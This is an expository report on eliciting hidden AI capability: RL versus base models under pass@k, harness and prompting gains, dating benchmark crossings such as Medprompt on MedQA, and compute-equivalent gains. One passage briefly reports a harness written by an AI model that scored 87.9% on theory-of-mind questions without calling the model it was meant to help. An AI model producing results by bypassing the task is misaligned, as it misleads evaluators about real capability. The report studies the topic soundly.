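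Harnesses kept getting simpler in later contests. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one more than the best human team. Willison (2025) quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, who said that the system had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" and that its first submission was correct for 11 of the problems. The system combined several general-purpose reasoning models, none of which OpenAI had trained specifically for the contest.

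Developers still used hand-made strategies, however. A month later, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Their harness grouped programs by behaviour and ranked the groups, much as OpenAI's had for o1-ioi. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines fine-tuning and RL with a harness that repeatedly refines each solution. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI system that beat every human contestant at AtCoder in 2026 also used what the company called a small harness to use more computing power during the contest.

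### Base models with many attempts

RL could have produced such gains by teaching models new ways to solve problems, or by making them use the right approach more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which was true by comparing RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared pass@k scores as the number of attempts (k) increased. If RL had taught new ways to solve problems, the trained model should have stayed ahead however many attempts each model got.

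The models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) scored higher with one attempt per problem, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

A hypothetical test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, the rates are 90% and 0.1%. The average score with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both at least once, while the RL model has only a 23% chance of solving B. The average pass@256 therefore falls from 99.7% to 61.3%.

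Lucky guesses could also lift the base model's score when it gets hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on maths problems it solved in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program had to pass every test.

The pattern does not always hold. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a 7-billion-parameter model followed the pattern, but a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. It also notes that pass@k can change with the sampling settings.

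Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more direct test on a small Qwen maths model. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the RL-trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. When they let the base model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. But its random attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, so these problems weren't far beyond it, and the result is only weak evidence about problems that base models almost never solve.

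Part of an apparent gain in reasoning may come from better formatting, a doubt that also applied to the maths result with 13 trained parameters. Du and colleagues briefly trained another small Qwen model with RL. The share of its answers in the required format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. When answers had to be both correct and in that format, the score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when the marking ignored format.

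They reproduced this effect without RL. They identified patterns in the model's internal activity that RL had strengthened, mostly linked to formatting and the start of new steps, and added those patterns to the base model as it ran. The base model's strict score rose to 19.2%. Evidently it could already work out many of these answers but hadn't presented them in a form the marking program accepted.

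### One opening word

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the particular words that account for RL's improvement. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then gave the base model different kinds of help and measured how much of that gain each one recovered.

| Help for the base model | Score on one attempt | Share of the RL gain |
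|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright, I" as the opening | 11.61% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top choice wherever the RL model disagrees | 14.74% | 51% |
| The RL model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Full RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

The RL model nearly always began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered about a third of the gain. The word contains no information about any problem, so any real improvement from adding it must have come from skill the base model already had. Careful working probably tended to follow such openings in Qwen's training text, which would explain the effect. Somebody could have found this trick without RL, just as people found "think step by step".

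The 35% figure is imprecise. Adding one more word, "I", halved the gain, and the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

The 90.5% result looks like much stronger evidence that the base model already had the skill. At each position, the base model and the RL model both read the problem and the answer so far, and each picks its most likely next token. If the tokens differ, the program uses the RL model's. This happens at only about 4% of positions, so the base model writes the other 96% of the answer.

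But the RL model processes all the text, determines where to intervene and supplies the token each time. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% means about 250 interventions per answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the other model could have written the answers without the RL model's help.

The small percentage doesn't limit how much the RL model can help, either. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits to specify, and 250 token choices can convey far more than that. The 13-parameter maths result is better evidence of latent skill in this respect, because those parameters stayed the same for every question and so couldn't provide help tailored to each one.

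Zhang and colleagues' control experiments support this reading. When the RL model only marked the positions and the base model used its own top choice there, the score was 14.74%. Using the RL model's tokens at those positions added another 3.7 points. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" at points set by a fixed rule lowered its score to 4.48%. RL therefore seems to have taught the model when to check its work, among other things.

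The experiment shows that the base model can do most of the work once something keeps it on the right path. It also suggests that pass@k can understate what RL contributed. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the RL model. Only its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, though its lead over the base model comes close.

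### Evidence that RL can add skills

A model may know every step of a solution without being able to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, but held back combinations such as *f*(*g*(*x*)). RL then taught the models to combine the functions. This ability appears to have been new, and the models could use it in unfamiliar settings.

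Small improvements in each step can also make a long solution possible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If RL raises the success rate of each step to 70%, it solves the problem 16.8% of the time.

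Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because the base model would fail in 128 attempts. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Whether the same improvement looks like a new skill or a latent one can therefore depend on the number of attempts. To see whether this happens in practice, they trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain was closely related to the product of the success rates on its steps.

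RL has trouble with problems that the model never solves. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt counts for or against a change according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The model then learns nothing from the problem. With *G* independent attempts and a success rate of *p*, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

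1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*.

For eight attempts, this is 94% when *p* is 30%, but only 0.8% when *p* is 0.1%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They sampled each training problem 256 times to find the ones a model solved rarely or never. They then fine-tuned that model on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems before running RL. They did this three times for each of five models.

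The training method raised average pass@256 on three maths tests by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the trained model solved 226. It also failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded.

These gains are weak evidence about RL alone, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods. Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's reasoning, unlike RL, raised a base model's score at every number of attempts. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on the MATH500 test with one attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for its base version. If the set-up kept the models from performing as well as they could, some of the improvement may have come from fixing that.

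Longer training may also add new skill. When Du and colleagues continued RL for 2,000 more steps, accuracy with format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Unlike much of the earlier gain, this was a real improvement in getting the right answer. It could still have come from making rare solutions more common, because they didn't report how often the base model solved the newly solved problems in this experiment.

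### Qu's three regimes

Qu argues that the effect of RL depends on what the model can do beforehand, as measured by how reliably it performs the individual steps and how often it produces complete solutions over many attempts.

| Regime | Individual steps | Complete solutions | What RL can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Turn up in samples | Make them much more common |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Rare or absent | Teach the model to combine steps, if some attempts succeed |
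| Acquisition-limited | Some missing | Rare or absent | Little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, and the second adds three to the leading digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The test problems required two to four operations. Qu prepared three small models in different ways, then gave them all the same RL. The table shows their success rates on one attempt, before and after RL.

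| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 examples of combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 examples of combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The two Qwen models could perform both operations but never produced a complete solution, so RL had nothing to reward. A hundred examples were enough for them to start producing some. According to the training logs, Gemma solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, although it had appeared to be in the same position as the Qwen models. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to build on.

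Most of the conflicting results are compatible because the studies examined different regimes. Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, as did Du and colleagues in their test of 29 problems, so the base models could match the RL-trained models when they had enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues created a composition-limited case, where RL could add something. In Cai and colleagues' study, the teacher's solutions probably did the same job as Qu's examples of combinations.

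This explanation is sensible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Nobody measured the individual steps in the maths studies, and Qu's own test used small models and an artificial task. Even in that test, success on the separate steps didn't reliably predict whether RL would work. Models trained on the first operation and 300 combinations scored almost zero on the second operation alone, yet RL raised their success on combinations from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that measuring the steps improves predictions. There is better evidence that RL works when the model already produces a few complete solutions during training.

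### What remains to be discovered after release

The claim that RL has absorbed prompting is largely right for simple prompts that tell a model how to reason. Such a prompt gets the model to write text it could already write, and if that text leads to more correct answers, RL can train the model to write it without the prompt. Adding "think step by step" to a current reasoning model's prompt is therefore unlikely to produce the gains it did in 2022.

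Reasoning training has absorbed only part of the gain from repeated sampling. Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods on competition maths, and all six produced models whose single-attempt scores were more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Some of the base model's extra correct answers may have been guesses, and a harness would still have to recognise which answers were correct. But the gap leaves room for better training or checkers to raise scores, at least for small models like those they tested.

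Training also can't restore information that a harness throws away. To pass the official human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra still needed a harness that kept its earlier reasoning. Developers could make models less dependent on such harnesses by training them to write better notes. Until they do, people can find gains of this kind after a model's release.

Prompts that tell the model what the user wants, such as the persona prompt that helped GPT-4.5 pass the Turing test, are also hard to absorb through training. Rewarding correct answers wouldn't teach a model to adopt such a persona by default, and most users wouldn't want the model to do so.

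## Dating the crossing

On 28 November 2023, researchers at Microsoft published the Medprompt result that took GPT-4 past 87% on MedQA. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 fifteen months earlier. Backdating the crossing, which means dating it to the underlying model instead of to the method that revealed it, would move it into 2022. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the date is for and on whether Microsoft tested the version that OpenAI finished training in 2022, which it probably did not.

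### Five candidate dates

GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI then tested and adjusted the model for seven months before releasing it on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. The crossing has five possible dates.

| Candidate date | What it is the date of | GPT-4 on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The parameters existed | August 2022 |
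| Internal use | The developer could use them | August 2022 to March 2023 |
| Public release | Outsiders could use them | 14 March 2023 |
| Demonstration | People knew that the model could pass | 28 November 2023 |
| Reproduction | Outsiders could check the result | From 12 December 2023 |

Most of these dates are less exact than they look. OpenAI kept improving the model after August, so the version it released in March probably had different parameters from the one it had at the end of training. It released the model in stages and gave all developers access only in July. The last date is the day Microsoft put its scripts online. Others could then repeat the result, but they may not have done so that day.

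The discovery lag is the time between a model's release and the discovery of the method that takes it past a baseline. Researchers rarely record the day of a discovery, so the lag is measured to the publication date instead, which makes it slightly too long.

### GPT-4 and Medprompt

The discovery lag for GPT-4 and the 87% figure is 259 days, counting from 14 March. But the first GPT-4 apparently didn't produce the winning score. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* calls the model "GPT-4". A year later, Nori and colleagues wrote that the original Medprompt had run on GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI announced that model on 6 November 2023 (Crouse 2023, *OpenAI DevDay*) and described it as the next generation of GPT-4. The lag is 22 days when counted from that announcement.

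Three weeks is a short time to develop and test such a method. The team may have designed Medprompt on the older GPT-4 and run the final tests on the new version. They may also have had early access to the new version, since at least one of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

Dating the crossing to March 2023 relies on a guess that the March model would have passed the human figure with Medprompt. That model scored 81.4% with five random examples. Medprompt added 6.3 points to the November score with that kind of prompt, and the same gain would have taken the March model to 87.7%. That is 0.7 points above the human figure, less than one standard error. A weaker model has more mistakes to correct, so it might have gained more, and the March model probably had a slightly better than even chance of passing.

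The later paper's main table lists the 81.4% under GPT-4 Turbo, but a footnote attributes it to the initial GPT-4. The footnote must be right, because the score first appeared in March 2023, before GPT-4 Turbo came out.

The lag also depends on the baseline. Nori and colleagues reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 with simple prompts scored far above the licensing exam's pass mark. If the pass mark is the baseline, the lag was less than three weeks.

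### Codex on BIG-Bench Hard

The dates for Codex are less exact. Chen and colleagues described the first Codex in July 2021, and Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. Suzgun and colleagues combined the two in October 2022, and Codex scored higher than the average human rater on 17 of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

That makes the lag 15 months at most. The true lag is shorter, because Suzgun and colleagues used a later version of Codex than the 2021 one.

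The method was public for about nine months before it produced this result. Nobody outside the BIG-Bench project could have noticed a crossing until June 2022, when the BIG-Bench paper came out with scores for human raters. Part of the delay was therefore due to the lack of a published human baseline rather than slow discovery.

The case for backdating is stronger for Codex than for GPT-4. Suzgun and colleagues tested Codex with both chain-of-thought and answer-only prompts, so a change of model can't explain the gain they found. A reasonable date for the crossing is the release of the Codex version they tested, but not July 2021.

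### ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Between those dates, ARC Prize verified that Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on the semi-private tasks in Poetiq's harness.

Two reports narrow down when this happened. On 29 November, The Decoder still described Poetiq's high scores as applying only to public tasks. When ARC Prize announced the 54%, it named Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model, with 37.6%. That ranking would have been out of date once GPT-5.2 had its score. The discovery lag was therefore between 11 and 23 days.

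GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 54.2% without Poetiq's harness. Both scores roughly tie the lower human figure of 53%. If they count as crossings, the harness brought the date forward by at most 12 days.

Medprompt seems to have brought its crossing forward by much more. Of the OpenAI models that Nori and colleagues compared, the next to pass 87% on MedQA with a plain prompt was o1-preview, in September 2024, more than nine months after Medprompt. GPT-4o had scored 84.4%. A model from another company may have passed 87% sooner.

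The date for the 60% baseline is harder to pin down, even on the public tasks. The Decoder's November article reported that Poetiq had beaten the human average of 60%, but a caption in its 25 December update, about the 75% score with GPT-5.2, said the system had passed 60% "for the first time". The update put the new score roughly 15 points above the previous best, so the November score was about 60%. The clear crossing on the public tasks came in December, and the crossing on the semi-private tasks came by 3 February 2026, when the leading score was 72.9%.

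Refinement loops existed before Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize describes two earlier examples, Berman's, which improved solutions written in ordinary language, and Pang's, which improved solutions written in Python. According to ARC Prize, the new finding is that commercial models released in late 2025 benefit from adding such loops. In this case, the method seems to have needed a good enough model.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

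Backdating assumes that a model can have a skill before anyone sees it. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about people. A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano, and one traditional explanation is that she would succeed if she tried.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to AI. On their account, a model can do a task if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the prompt and how the tester samples answers. A model tries to do a task, in their sense, when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't require the model to have intentions.

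One suggested practical test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to edit the prompt. The model's answer should change if the edit is relevant to the task and stay the same if it isn't. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition, and it will still answer 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, which makes the correct answer 58.

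Changing a decisive blood result in a medical question should change the diagnosis, but reordering the answer options should not. Medprompt's shuffling of the answer options is a version of the reordering check, although it was meant to raise the score.

This account supports backdating in simple cases. It requires only that suitable conditions exist, so a model can have a skill before anyone discovers the right prompt. But several parts of it limit how far a crossing can go back:

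- **Memorised answers don't count.** A model that recalls the answer key isn't doing the task the test is meant to measure, however reliable it is.
- **Fine-tuning makes a new model.** If the fine-tuning took very little compute, Harding and Sharadin accept it as indirect evidence that the original model already had the skill.
- **Complex scaffolding can also make a new model.** A better prompt is a background condition. A program that chains many model calls together may be better described as a new system, with its own date.

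Harding and Sharadin consider the boundary of a model largely a matter of convention, so their account doesn't settle whether Poetiq's loop revealed a skill in Gemini 3 Pro or created a new system. For dating the crossing, it is safer to treat the result as a new system. The 54% is then attributed to a combination that people can identify and test, with no claim about what Gemini 3 Pro could do alone.

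They also distinguish a model's general ability from what it can do in a particular deployment. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer, the model could still write such answers, but users of the product would never see them. The same distinction explains why one crossing can have two dates. In December 2023, for example, Microsoft got GPT-4 past the expert level on MMLU using confidence scores that the public couldn't yet see.

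A different definition would give many crossings a later date. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured test conditions. Under this definition, a model that succeeds only with one elaborate prompt would have a narrow capability at best. This definition is a better guide to what an ordinary user will get from a model, while Harding and Sharadin's is better suited to asking what the model's parameters can support.

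### The case for backdating

If a model's parameters haven't changed, the date when it is first shown to pass a human baseline partly reflects which models researchers happened to study and what they tried. For example, if two companies release equally good models on the same day, thousands of people might experiment with the first and get it past the baseline in three months, while the second has few users and takes a year. Dating each crossing by its first demonstration would put the models nine months apart, although they were equally capable from the start.

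Backdating the crossing to the model's release also suits decisions about safety. A company that releases a model's parameters can't take them back when someone finds a better prompt, so before releasing them it has to consider what people may later get the model to do, as well as what its own tests have shown.

### The case against it

One objection to using the model's date is that finding the method is itself progress. Somebody had to think of chain-of-thought prompting and show that it worked. If every resulting gain were backdated to the model, the history of AI would show better models in 2021 and no improvement from prompting in 2022.

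A second objection is that backdating has no natural stopping point. Suppose three models, released in January of 2023, 2024 and 2025, solve a problem in 0.01%, 1% and 60% of attempts. If a model has the skill when it is more likely than not to solve the problem within the allowed attempts, the date depends on the allowance:

| Attempts allowed | First model to qualify | Its chance of at least one success |
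|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2025 | 60% |
| 100 | January 2024 | 63% |
| 10,000 | January 2023 | 63% |

With unlimited attempts, a program that picks words at random would count as having passed the human baseline. Harding and Sharadin use such a program to explain why a capability requires reliable success. Wang and colleagues make this requirement more exact by setting a minimum chance of success within a limited compute budget, which excludes lucky guesses. The tester still chooses the minimum and the budget, but stating them at least lets others check the date.

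Help from a harness builder creates the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a harness that scored 87.9% on theory-of-mind questions without calling the model it was meant to help. The harness would have scored the same with any language model, so unrestricted backdating could assign the result to a model from 2018. Harding and Sharadin's account avoids this because the model didn't produce the answers.

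The last objection is that a skill nobody can use has no effects. No patient or hospital benefited in March 2023 from a prompting method that Microsoft published in November. Someone may have found a similar method privately, but that possibility isn't evidence that anyone did. For questions about jobs or medical practice, even the demonstration date may be too early, since people still have to adopt the method.

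These objections are strong enough that the default date for a crossing should be the date it was demonstrated. The claim that an older model could have passed the baseline is separate and needs its own evidence.

### Rules between the two extremes

One compromise is to backdate a crossing only to the first day when the model was available, the method was known and somebody could afford to use it. This rules out earlier dates that depend on unlimited sampling. It also gives a sensible date for Poetiq. Refinement loops already existed, so the earliest possible date is Gemini 3 Pro's release on 18 November.

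The rule works less well for Medprompt. Worked examples, chain of thought and voting were all public before GPT-4 came out, but nobody had published this combination. The crossing could move back to March 2023 if it is enough that the parts were known, but it stays in November if somebody must have combined them. The earlier date is quite plausible, because GPT-4 needed only worked examples with its own reasoning to pass 87%, scoring 87.3%.

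One way to define "affordable" is costing no more than paying people for the same work. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study each attempted about 33 test grids for a fee of $115 to $150, plus $5 for each one they solved. They solved 62%, so each solved grid cost about $11 or $12. Poetiq's verified system cost $30.57 per task and solved 54%, or about $57 per solved task. With GPT-5.2, Poetiq reported a cost of under $8 per task and a score of 75%, or less than $11 per solved task. By this standard, the system became affordable on 25 December, although the 75% score is for the public tasks.

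A simpler compromise is to give an interval from the model's release to the demonstration:

| Crossing | Model released | Demonstrated | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, 87% on MedQA | 6 November 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 22 days |
| The same, if the first GPT-4 could also have passed | 14 March 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 259 days |
| Codex with chain of thought, 17 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | After July 2021 | October 2022 | Under 15 months |
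| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness, 53% on ARC-AGI-2 | 18 November 2025 | 29 November to 11 December 2025 | 11 to 23 days |

The interval is the better rule for most purposes because it doesn't require anyone to decide when an idea became known, and readers can choose the end that suits their question. Its weakness is that the early end is only a limit. An interval that starts in March 2023 doesn't show that the March model could have passed, so it should be stated with the condition in the table's second row.

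### Rerunning the old model

The direct way to test a backdated crossing is to run the old model with the new method. For MedQA, a full comparison needs four scores:

| Model | Five random examples | Medprompt |
|---|---|---|
| First GPT-4 | 81.4% | Missing |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.9% | 90.2% |

The 83.9% presumably comes from GPT-4 Turbo, since it appears in the same November experiments. The missing score would show whether the crossing should be dated to March.

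Cost is not much of an obstacle. Nori and colleagues list GPT-4 Turbo at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. OpenAI had described it as three times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and twice as cheap for output, which implies about $30 and $60 for the first GPT-4. At those prices, the 1,273 test questions would cost about $690 if each of Medprompt's five calls per question used 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Building the example library might add $275.

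Getting hold of the model is the harder problem. A copy of OpenAI's model list, *GPT 4*, shows that the company planned to support the March 2023 version only until 14 June 2023, more than five months before Medprompt. A company may keep an old version available longer than planned, but outsiders depend on its decision. If a model's parameters are public, anyone who has saved a copy can run it years later.

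The old model's context window may also be too short for the method. The first GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens. If a worked example with reasoning takes 500 tokens, the standard version of Medprompt, with five examples, fits easily, but the larger version, with 20, doesn't. For ARC-AGI-3, at one token per cell, two boards would fill the window. Because this is a limit of the old model itself, a method that needs more space can't be used to backdate the crossing.

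Leaked questions are a subtler obstacle. The original questions may already have been in the model's training data, and the designers of the new method may have tuned the method on them. A model with fixed parameters can't learn a test that appears after its training ends, so old models are useful for new exams. The safest rerun would use questions published after both the model and the method were finished, and a new human baseline for those questions.

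### The retrospective chess experiment

In a similar experiment with chess, *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how early a computer running modern software could have matched Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on special chess chips and fairly simple algorithms. Hippke tested a much later program, Stockfish 8, at the speeds of older machines.

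Hippke ran 10,000 matches on modern hardware and limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, to imitate a slower machine with the same thinking time. Games against older chess programs helped calibrate the ratings. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. An ordinary PC processor from 1994, the 486 DX4 at 100 MHz, runs about 70 million.

By this estimate, a desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue won. The difference between 68 and 70 is much smaller than Hippke's error in estimating computing power, perhaps 20%. The dates of the machines could also be wrong by up to two years, but the crossing would still fall before 1997. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke estimates that Stockfish would have been rated about 3000 on a typical PC of 1997.

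The simulation is less realistic about memory, because it gave the older machines as much as a modern one has. The result also depends on the kind of program. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on old hardware.

The experiment shows that a crossing can be possible years before it happens, and that a rerun can help estimate the delay. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse test, which runs the old program on a newer machine. Running both tests helps separate software progress from hardware progress, much as the four MedQA scores would separate the effect of a better model from that of a better prompt.

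The analogy doesn't support backdating, though, because Medprompt helped bring out medical knowledge that the first GPT-4 already had from its training, whereas a 1994 PC had no chess skill to bring out. Stockfish supplied all the skill, and its programmers drew on many years of later work and on machines far faster than a 486. Nobody in 1994 could have got the same result by spending an afternoon writing better instructions for the PC.

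Training a new model with current methods on 2020 chips and a 2020 budget would be a closer AI equivalent of Hippke's experiment. It would measure how much more developers could have done with old hardware, but it wouldn't show what any 2020 model could do.

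## Estimating how much capability is still hidden

Hippke estimates that an ordinary 1994 PC running Stockfish could have played chess as well as Kasparov. This is an example of a hardware overhang, where computers could do much more with software that nobody had written yet. A capability overhang is the unseen performance that better elicitation could get from existing AI models. Either can exist without the other. A warehouse of idle chips is a hardware overhang even if every existing model already performs as well as it can, and a model can have an undiscovered skill even when every chip is in use.

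Nobody can measure a capability overhang directly, because nobody knows the best way to elicit it. A model's score reflects only the methods testers have tried, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about "a testing configuration" unless it describes the elicitation.

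The lower bound can be far below what a model can actually do. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, give two examples from computer security. Meta reported that AI succeeded on 5% of one kind of software attack and 24% of another. Google's Project Zero team then made straightforward changes to the harness and reached 100% and 76%. On a different security test, GPT-4o's best published score was 40% until a team spent five weeks on elicitation and raised it to 92%.

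However, a score is a lower bound on a model's skill only if the successes are genuine. Luck, leaked answers or cheating can push the score above the model's real skill.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare elicitation methods tested on different benchmarks. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement.

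Suppose a developer trains three models of the same design and tests them without any special help:

| Training compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40% |
| 10 units | 50% |
| 100 units | 60% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The middle model used *C* = 10 units of compute and scores 50%, but a new prompt raises its score to 57%. On this curve, an unaided model would need *C*′ = 10 × 10^(7/10), or about 50 units, to score 57%, so the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C* ≈ 5. If the human baseline is 55%, the prompt takes the model past a score that would otherwise have required about 32 units.

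Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, which rarely included enough models to draw such a curve, so they mostly calculated a minimum gain. If a small model with the method beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's. In one case, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model picked the best. This beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which took about 26 times as much compute to train.

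Their 2023 survey was the first to put many such methods on one scale. It covered five kinds of enhancement:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on school maths | None | Up to 10 times higher |
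| Harness | LATS, which searches through many possible steps | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Better training data | A model trains on puzzles it wrote and a program checked | Over 22 on programming | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

The usual summary is that these methods improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. The 1% covers only the compute for fine-tuning, not people's work or the cost of running the model. The running cost matters little for one demonstration but a great deal for a product with millions of users.

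### Why the multipliers are rough

If a technique improves a model's score on one benchmark as much as 20 times more training compute would, the model still isn't as good overall as one trained with that much compute, because extra training usually helps with many tasks at once. Davidson and colleagues found that the model that learned to use tools got much better at maths but did not improve significantly at translation, even though it had a translation tool. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method does best.

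The multiplier can be large simply because more training compute barely raises scores on a particular test. If each tenfold increase in compute in the example added only 2 points, the same 7-point gain would be worth 10^(7/2), or about 3,200 times more compute, even though the prompt was no better. The estimate for chain of thought has a milder version of this problem. Its multiplier of about 9 comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. The multiplier was smaller with models from another study.

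The curve also stops at the largest model. If the prompt took the 100-unit model from 60% to 67%, a tester would have to guess how much compute an unaided model needs for 67%, since none has reached it. Davidson and colleagues extended the curve for Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text. On a hard maths test, this gave a gain of 1,700 from fine-tuning and 1.2 million when Minerva also used voting. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. This limit matters most for the newest models, whose hidden abilities people most want to estimate.

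Finally, the gains from different methods can't simply be multiplied, because some methods correct the same mistakes. DeepMind combined six methods in its programming model AlphaCode, which together raised one version's score from 6.7% to 12.2%, a gain of about 6. The last method lowered the score slightly, from 12.4% to 12.2%. Multiplying the figures in the survey would therefore greatly overstate the total overhang. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to forecast how the total grows as people discover more methods, but concluded that there wasn't enough data.

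### Newer estimates

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to reasoning training. On a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as a model like GPT-4o would have done with about nine times more training compute. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated multiple was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Roughly half of that gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer.

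These estimates are uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. They also measure improvements that companies have already built into their products, so they can't show how much remains hidden.

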